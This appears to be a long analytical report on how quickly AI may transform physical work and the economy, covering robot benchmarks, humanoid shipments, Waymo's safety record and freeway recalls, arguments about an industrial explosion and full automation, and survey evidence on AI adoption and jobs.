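The robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its model in three real homes that weren't in its training data. *π0.5* (2025) reports that the robots consistently succeeded at putting items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink. The company had trained the model on a mixture of robot recordings and web material, which was meant to help it work in new places, according to *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026). The test is good evidence that robots can do a few chores in an unfamiliar home. However, the company chose the chores and tested its own product, and three homes is a small sample.

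*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared four models on the same real tasks: cleaning a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. The best model, Physical Intelligence's earlier π0, succeeded about 72% of the time in the standard setting and about 58% with objects it hadn't seen before. ACT, which learns each task without first training on other robot data, fell from 48% to 5% between the same two settings.

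This suggests that broad training helps a robot cope with new objects, but it doesn't guarantee success. The other two models, OpenVLA and RDT-1B, also had broad training but succeeded only about 13% of the time even in the standard setting.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports better results from August of this year. Its model, VLAct, succeeded at 92.5% of short tasks with familiar objects, compared with 77.5% for a similar model without the same extra training. On longer tasks with unfamiliar objects, VLAct scored 82.5% and the other model 47.5%. In one version, the researchers replaced every object with a kind the model hadn't trained on, including a toy chicken and a pepper.

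The researchers gave credit for each completed step, so the score of 82.5% is not the share of long tasks that the robot finished. A robot that always did four steps out of five would score 80% without finishing any task. The researchers also ran each task only ten times, and eight successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%.

Even a high success rate on each step can be too low for useful work. If tidying a kitchen takes 20 steps and a robot succeeds at each step 92.5% of the time, it will complete the whole job without an error only 21% of the time. To reach 90%, it would need to succeed at each step 99.5% of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again could manage with a lower rate, although trying again doesn't help much with mistakes that are hard to undo, such as dropping a glass. The ability to recover may therefore matter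 as much as getting things right the first time.

These experiments use different robots, objects and scoring rules, so we can't measure the rate of progress by comparing them. They do show that robots have passed the second level for some simple chores. Robots are still nowhere near being able to do any ordinary task in an unfamiliar place.

### Humanoid robots

Companies make humanoid robots because buildings and tools are designed for the human body. Production is growing fast from a small base. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). Another firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000 and put the growth at 432% (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026).

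Chinese industry groups give much higher figures. One claimed that Chinese companies alone had shipped more than 30,000. The head of another put the number above 40,000, according to Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The groups may be using a looser definition of "humanoid", but they also have an interest in making the industry look large, so I put more weight on the lower counts. Growth continued in the third quarter, when Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

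Shipments don't measure how many robots do useful work, because a buyer may want one for a laboratory or a trade show. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports growing industrial use, but Liao describes leading manufacturers as using robots on trial factory lines. For comparison, factories already use more than four million ordinary industrial robots, most of which are arms that repeat one job. A better measure would be the number of hours that customers pay for humanoids to work without a remote operator.

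### What driving shows

Driving is the best-measured case of AI working in the physical world. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with no one in the driver's seat. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that these cars can drive without supervision, but only under certain conditions. No car can yet drive itself under all conditions.

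Driverless cars took decades to develop. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States, while people controlled the accelerator and brakes. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo, which first offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026, 31 years after the minivan's trip, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

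Waymo's ridership grew fastest at the start. It rose from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek calculated in *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* that at that rate it could reach a million by early 2026. But Joshua Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the company was giving a little over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. The latest doubling, from 250,000 to half a million, took about 19 months. Forecasts that extend the early growth of humanoid robot shipments could be too high for the same reason.

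**Safety on city streets.** Waymo compared its cars' crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 crashes that injured someone per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. They also had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

This result holds up well, although a company's study of its own safety deserves some suspicion. Waymo raised the human crash rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes. The insurers' institute did its own study of about 50 million miles and found 81% fewer, although it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. In that study, Waymo had 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds than human drivers in San Francisco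 but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

The comparison has limits. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. There is also too little data to compare death rates. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three over the distance Waymo's cars had driven.

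Waymo's cars have done much worse at recognising closed freeway lanes. The company stopped its freeway rides in May and said in a federal recall report that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. It resumed the rides at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active closure near Burlingame, California, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the 5 November incident caused no collisions or injuries.

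On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every other state too, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company also issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police gave hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had already corrected the hand-signal defect but had no final fix for the freeway defect, according to Hale (2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

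Self-driving cars can be much safer than people on average and still fail in situations that most drivers find easy, such as understanding a row of cones or a police officer's raised hand. Because the cars run similar software, many of them can make the same mistake. If one car ignores a closed lane, its operator may have to take the whole fleet off the freeway, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't keep other people from driving there. But a good fix can also reach the whole fleet at once, while people have to learn from their mistakes individually.

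Waymo hasn't yet shown that it can compete on cost. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though the division also contains other businesses and Waymo is spending heavily to expand. In California, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles that quarter without a rider, up from 41.1% the quarter before, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Remote staff helped a stopped car about four times for every 100 rides.

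Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in California that quarter. Californians drive roughly 80 billion miles in three months, so Waymo accounted for about one mile in 2,400.

Robots may take less time to develop than driverless cars did. A driving mistake can kill someone, so developers had to make the cars extremely reliable before selling rides, whereas a robot that folds shirts badly does little harm. Robot developers can also start with models that already recognize shirts, while Google had no such models when it began its driverless car project in 2009. But driving is a single task with painted lines and written rules, and millions of people have recorded themselves doing it. A robot that has to do everything a plumber does will have much less guidance from its surroundings.

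### Robots that build robots

Some researchers think that advanced AI would make all this happen much sooner. If AI can do the work of the best engineers, it can design better robot hands and training methods, and then run the factories. *The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes how this could lead to very fast growth in physical production.

At first, AI would direct human workers. The essay's guess is that this could make each worker about twice as productive and organisations about three times as effective, while the number of people doing manual work might double. Together, these would multiply output by twelve, which the essay rounds to about ten. Robots would then gradually replace the workers, until robots could build more robots without human labour. From then on, the more robots there were, the faster they could build new ones.

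*The industrial explosion* predicts that this will start later and move more slowly than the feedback in AI research. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, but robot technology may take one to four years to double. Building a robot also takes much longer than copying a program.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Growing from one million robots to one billion, a thousandfold increase, takes about ten doublings. That would take ten years if the number doubled every year and fifty if it doubled every five years, so someone could accept that the number will keep doubling and still not expect to live to see a billion robots.

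What determines the doubling time? A simple model helps here. Let each robot need a certain amount of equipment, which includes the robot itself and its share of the factories, mines and power stations behind it. If y is the value of new equipment that each robot produces in a year, K is the value of the equipment it needs, and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year, then

doubling time = 0.69 / (y/K − d)

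The table uses invented figures, with y at $30,000 and d at 10%.

| Equipment needed per robot | Doubling time | Time from one million to one billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 1.1 years | 11 years |
| $100,000 | 3.5 years | 35 years |
| $200,000 | 14 years | 138 years |

Needing five times as much equipment makes growth about thirteen times slower, because most of what the robots make in the last case replaces worn-out equipment. To double every year, as Binder expects, robots would have to add to the stock of equipment at a continuously compounded rate of about 69% a year, after replacing everything that broke. That is possible if robots become cheap and work day and night, but the slowest part of the supply chain can hold back the rest. A factory that could double its production of robot arms every six months would still have to wait for motors and copper, and new mines often take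 more than ten years to open. Advanced AI could speed up some of this, for instance by finding substitutes for scarce metals, but new mines would still need permits.

Today's fast growth in humanoid shipments is weak evidence for or against this argument, because people still do most of the work of building these robots and investors pay for much of it. The feedback would begin only when robots did most of the work of building more robots.

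### Rodney Brooks's objections

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is the best-known skeptic of humanoids. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that billions of dollars of training won't teach today's humanoids to use their hands well. Much of his argument is about touch. The human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors (Fortune, 2025), which we use constantly without noticing. A robot trained on video has data on how a hand moves, but not on the pressure, slipping or stickiness that guided the movement.

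One reply is that teleoperators can fold clothes and load dishwashers even though they often feel little or nothing through the robots they control. This shows that sight is enough for many chores, though not necessarily for finding a dropped screw behind a boiler, where a plumber works almost entirely by feel. Engineers could also build better touch sensors, perhaps with help from advanced AI, but developers would then have to collect touch data almost from scratch because the internet has so little of it.

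Brooks objects to large walking robots on safety grounds because they can fall on people. Scientific American quotes his advice "to not come closer than 3 meters to a full size walking robot". A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs about eight times as much and falls from twice the height, so it hits the ground with about 16 times the energy. So a video of a child-sized robot tumbling harmlessly is poor evidence that an adult-sized one would be safe in a nursing home. Wheels or a wide base would largely solve this problem, but the robot might then be unable to use stairs.

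In September 2025 Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had called it "a few-years-away problem". Both have a stake in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips that robot developers use, and Brooks co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

These objections are stronger against humanoids than against physical automation in general, since a warehouse can use robots without legs. Brooks himself expects plenty of robots called humanoids in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither today's models nor people. His objections are also mostly about what people can build with today's methods, while Forethought's argument is about what would happen after AI had overtaken human engineers. Brooks could be right about the 2020s and Forethought about the decades after.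 They disagree only if advanced AI arrives within a few years, as some forecasters expect. I think robots would then improve much faster than Brooks expects, because so much of the present difficulty is in the software, but developing hands and building factories would still take years.

### What would count against the forecast

A yearly trial in homes could test the claim that advanced AI will quickly solve robotics. An independent group would give the best robots and some newly hired cleaners the same chores in a hundred randomly chosen homes, and record the breakages, the total cost and any help from remote staff. If robots still failed at most of the chores after their developers had spent five years using AI that surpassed the best human researchers, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

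People should also try the chores by controlling the robots remotely, using the robots' hands and sensors. If they succeeded where the software failed, better AI could probably close the gap. If they failed too, the hardware would be the obstacle, and Brooks's objection about touch would look much stronger. His forecast would be wrong if a company made a steady profit from dexterous humanoids before September 2035 without remote operators doing the work.

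The industrial explosion can be tested only once robots do most of the work of making robots. If the number of robots then took more than five years to double, despite plenty of demand and no legal limit on production, the explosion would be too slow to transform physical work within a few decades. Waymo offers an earlier test. If its cars still couldn't reliably recognise a closed freeway lane at the end of 2028, after two more years of rapid AI progress, that would suggest that software progress reaches the physical world much more slowly than the forecast assumes.

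## How far and how fast AI spreads through the economy

Even a robot that could do everything a plumber does would change little until people used it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from invention into ordinary use by firms and people. The forecast that AI will do most work depends on diffusion as much as on AI's abilities. People often defend that forecast with figures that don't measure diffusion.

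### Five measures of adoption

Most of the best figures come from two American surveys. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports what working-age adults say each quarter about their use of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and Kent Applied tabulates the answers in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured AI use by task. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they regularly did with AI.

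| Measure | Latest American figure | Does it bear on "most economic activity"? |
|---|---|---|
| People who use AI | 60.8% of adults aged 18 to 64, and 40.5% of workers for their jobs (August 2026) | Hardly. An occasional question to a chatbot counts. |
| Firms that use AI | 25.0% of firms with employees (late October 2026) | Hardly. One use in one department counts. |
| Tasks people do with AI | About 20% (August 2025 to May 2026) | A little, but people still do these tasks. |
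| Tasks AI does without human help | No official figure, but probably a few percent at most | Yes |
| Output | AI may have raised output per hour by up to 1.7% | Yes, but it needs care |

Counting firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a supermarket chain, so it can understate how many people work for firms that use AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of American firms used AI last winter, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. TechInformed reports a survey of executives that suggests 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI.

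The wording of survey questions also affects measured adoption. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. Measured adoption rose from about 10% to about 18%, as Tabarrok notes in *AI and Employment* (2026). In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" because of a presidential order, as Willison explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Reported use barely moved after the second change, but comparisons over several years are unreliable.

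Bick and colleagues describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". More than 40% of tasks have adoption rates above 20%, but only 2.8% have rates above 50%, and none exceeds 70%. The average adoption rate across tasks is 20%, estimated from the midpoint of each band in their chart. Even that average overstates how much of the work AI does, because someone who regularly uses AI for reports may still write most of each report. Workers spend only 5.3% of their hours using AI.

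These surveys don't measure how much work AI does alone, but the time it saves workers gives a rough guide. Workers' answers imply that AI saves 2.1% of all working hours. If AI did a tenth of their tasks alone, it should save them much more. Time savings don't include work that firms have taken away from people altogether, but that still seems rare. Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms use AI to help people with tasks and only 2% have reduced employment.

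The output figure is also based on time saved. When workers were saving 1.6% of hours, the tracker's team estimated that AI had raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since the release of ChatGPT, according to Vistage, a company that coaches executives. Applying the same ratio to the 2.1% of hours saved gives a productivity gain of about 1.7%. This is probably the best current estimate for the whole economy, but it is rough. People may misjudge the time they save or use it unproductively, and the estimate leaves out improvements in the quality of work.

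Share of output can also be a misleading measure in the long run. Machines do most of the heavy work on American farms, yet farming is only about 1% of the economy, partly because machines made food cheap. If AI did most of the world's work very cheaply, people might spend most of their money on whatever humans still did. The clearest test of the forecast is therefore how much of today's work AI does without human help, though this measure has the worst data.

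### The argument for full automation

Full automation is a state in which machines can do all economically valuable work without human labour. Barnett and colleagues argue for it roughly as follows:

1. A machine could in principle do any task that a person does.
2. Tools that help people can do only as much as the available people can supervise, but a firm can buy as many fully automatic systems as it likes.
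3. Automatic systems will therefore be far more competitive, and firms that don't use them will lose to firms that do.
4. So machines will eventually do virtually every job.

Their comparison of a vacuum cleaner with cleaning robots depends on the second premise. If a better vacuum cleaner cut the time needed to clean a room from an hour to half an hour, a thousand rooms would still take 500 hours of human work. A company with robots could clean more rooms without hiring anyone.

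The same three founders of Mechanize expect the change to take longer than this example might suggest. In *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), they point out that programs called compilers already write nearly all machine code, yet software engineers still have jobs. They expect AI to write most code soon, while engineers spend more time planning features and coordinating with other teams. In their view, the profession would end only when AI could do nearly everything a person can do at a computer. AI could therefore take over coding earlier than most office work and still replace software engineers later than most other office workers. A company whose AI writes 80% of its code may therefore still be far from able to replace its engineers.

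A machine can be better than a person at a job and still not be worth using for it. Suppose an hour on a scarce AI chip earns $100 in drug research but would save only $20 in bookkeeping. The owner would lose $80 by switching it to bookkeeping, so firms keep hiring bookkeepers. Economists call this comparative advantage. It protects jobs only while chips are scarce. If AI could do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $2 and firms had plenty of it, a bookkeeper could hardly charge more than $2 for the same work. Altman estimates that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. If so, this protection might not last long.

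Liability for mistakes can delay automation even where AI charges much less than a person. Suppose a lawyer charges $200 to check a contract and misses a serious problem 1% of the time, at an average cost of $50,000. The full expected cost is $700. An AI that charges $5 but misses a serious problem 2% of the time has an expected cost of $1,005. It becomes the cheaper choice once its error rate falls below about 1.4%. Bick and colleagues suggest that liability may already limit AI use in care and safety work, and that privacy and compliance rules may explain why clerical workers use AI less than one would expect from its abilities.

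A legislature can reserve a job for people however good the machines get. Barnett and colleagues would reply that such a country will fall behind. That threat is serious for a country that bans AI from its factories, but much less so for one that requires human judges or teachers, because French court cases don't move to a cheaper court in Singapore. Laws that protect local services could therefore last a long time, although everyone in the country would pay more for those services.

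Some people may prefer human workers even when machines perform better. Computers have played chess better than people for decades, but fans still follow human champions. Many patients may similarly want a human nurse. But some people who like human waiters will eat elsewhere if the waiters double the bill. If machines make most goods cheap, though, people who still have an income can afford more human service.

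Better AI weakens the objections about cost and liability, but it doesn't automatically change laws or tastes. The argument is therefore fairly persuasive about most of today's tasks but much less so about "virtually all" jobs. It also gives little indication of how fast AI will spread.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They expect it to take that long because, after a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. They expect progress to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will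 be small.

Factory electrification is the classic example of such a delay. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David asked why computers had done so little for productivity and compared them with electric motors. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but by 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly another twenty years to reach half.

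Old factories had one steam engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to each machine. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter, single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few owners would demolish a sound factory to do this, so many waited until the old one wore out. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the increase to electric motors.

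Some companies seem to be reorganising around AI, as factory owners once did around the electric motor. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use its Claude models, found that the most valuable uses often involved changing roles and workplaces to suit AI. The companies were all Anthropic's customers, so their experience may not be typical.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) developed the slower view further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They criticise both people who ignore such bottlenecks and people who treat them as permanent. In medicine, for example, AI might discover drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take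 years. They think the next question should be whether regulators can safely speed up trials, for instance by testing some effects in computer simulations.

This view conflicts less with the Mechanize essay than with the expectation that AI will transform the whole economy within a few years of overtaking human experts. Barnett and colleagues call full automation inevitable but give no date for it, so it could still be fifty years away.

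### Could AI install itself?

AI can do some of the work of adapting a company to use it, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. An AI agent can already write the software that connects it to a company's records, and a better one might reorganise a whole department. New companies could also build themselves around AI from the start. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that younger firms were more likely to use AI. If such firms grow quickly, the economy can change even if older firms don't.

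This is the best reason to doubt that AI will take as long to spread as electricity did. It applies most clearly to software and office work, where an agent can make many of the changes itself. An agent can draft a new contract in seconds, but the other company still has to agree to it. An agent also can't vote for a change in the law or make a hospital's managers trust it with patients.

According to the Harvard tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of American workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. But the comparison favors AI, because employers had to buy each personal computer and often train someone to use it, whereas most workers can open a chatbot on a device they already have.

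Firms are adopting AI more slowly. The Census Bureau's estimate of the share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, before the survey's wording last changed. At that pace, half of firms would use AI by late 2029, many of them only for a few tasks. Use is also still light. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

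The share of work hours in which workers report using AI fell in the latest figures. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, put the share at 6.3% in the spring, and the tracker's August figure is 5.3%. One weak quarter may reflect little more than who answered the survey, but it is a reason not to assume that use will keep rising smoothly.

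### Why the last human steps matter so much

Suppose a process takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of it ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 don't change. The whole process now takes 28 days, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the process would still take 20 days, so it could never be more than five times as fast. If a share r of the work stays the same and AI does the rest s times faster, then

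speed-up = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows how the result changes as the unchanged share falls.

| Share left unchanged | AI does the rest 10 times faster | AI does the rest 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
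| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 0% | 10 times | 100 times | None |

If AI does four-fifths of a job ten times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole job gets done 3.6 times faster. Making AI another ten times faster raises that speed-up only to 4.8, while halving the unchanged share instead raises it to 5.3. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that better models alone may do little for an organisation with slow approvals.

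But the table also supports the Mechanize argument. Each time a firm halves the part that people still do, the limit doubles, so the gain from removing human steps grows as fewer remain. The economy could look nearly unchanged for years and then change quickly as the last steps disappear.

Anthropic already has a bottleneck of this kind. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and if the agents doubled their output, reading it would take the whole week. Employees are responding by building tools to monitor the agents and reduce the human share of the work, but this works only if they can safely leave most of the output unread.

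The formula describes how long one process takes, but employment also depends on demand. Suppose a project that used to take 100 hours of human work now takes 20. If customers want twice as many projects, employment falls to 40% of its old level, but if they want ten times as many, it doubles. Demand can grow enough to raise employment. Erdil and colleagues note that the number of software engineers grew over 25 years in which new tools greatly reduced the effort of building a website. But if projects no longer need any human hours, extra demand creates no jobs of this kind.

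### Jobs and productivity so far

AI hasn't yet caused widespread job losses in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. Employment at the firms in the records rose by about 6% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It rose by about 4% even in the fifth of jobs with the most tasks that AI could do or help with.

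Young workers have done worse. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. This leaves employment in the first group about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the second. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Most of it comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from young people leaving their jobs, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

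AI may be part of the cause. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms. They also found that employment fell among young people in work that relies on written, teachable knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on practice. We would expect this pattern if AI can replace what a graduate learned from a textbook but not what a manager learned from twenty years of working with clients.

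But the study can't show that AI caused the gap. The same economists warn in a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the gap shrinks when they allow for education and is larger in their data than in national surveys. Some differences between the occupations also began before generative AI was widely used. A brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reports that other researchers have found similar effects in the United States and Britain from 2022. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so it can't explain a fall that began earlier that year.

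The British findings resemble the American ones. But when Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, nine in ten saw no effect from AI on jobs or productivity at their firms over three years. Both results could be true, because a firm can hire fewer graduates and more experienced workers without changing its total number of employees.

American firms gave similar answers in a larger Census Bureau survey last winter. Asked how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, whereas employees expected it to add jobs. A 1.4% productivity gain over three years would be useful, but far less than full automation would bring.

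The benefits are also very uneven. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults for *AI and Time at Work* (2026) and found that 9% of workers, who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Eight hours is a fifth of a 40-hour week, so if every worker saved that much, the total would be about ten times what the tracker measures. Many jobs don't suit AI that well, but the gap suggests that wider use of today's models could still save much more time.

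AI has spread through the economy far more slowly than the technology has improved. METR's latest estimate is that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. The FRED Blog reports that the share of work hours saved by AI rose from 1.6% in late 2024 to 2.2% in the spring of 2026. At that rate, the share doubles every three to four years. If that rate held, AI would save half of all work hours by the early 2040s. This date is only an illustration, because growth could speed up as the last human steps disappear, or it could stop long before then.

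Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the American economy in 2030. In the model, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of economic growth, but wages and job prospects for knowledge workers get worse if growth is faster than anything in economic history. The model doesn't predict which outcome is likely, because its results depend on assumptions about AI's abilities and adoption.

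### What would count against economy-wide diffusion

Suppose that by the end of 2030 AI could reliably complete month-long office projects in tests, but it still saved American workers less than 5% of their hours, and firms employed about as many people for the same output. It would be hard to believe that AI soon becomes widely used once it is more capable. The forecast could still come true, but probably not within the few years that many AI developers expect.

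Statistical agencies could get better evidence by recording how many minutes people spend on each finished piece of work, such as an insurance claim. If that time fell by 80% and then stayed level for ten years, even where the law allowed firms to remove people entirely, it would seriously weaken the argument for full automation. If it kept falling towards zero in many industries, the remaining human steps would look temporary.

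Researchers could also test this with new firms, which have no old organisation to change. They could compare start-ups built around AI with other start-ups in industries that need few licences. If the AI firms were no more productive after ten years and had won no more customers, slow-moving organisations couldn't be the main obstacle, and AI would be less useful in practice than its test scores suggest.
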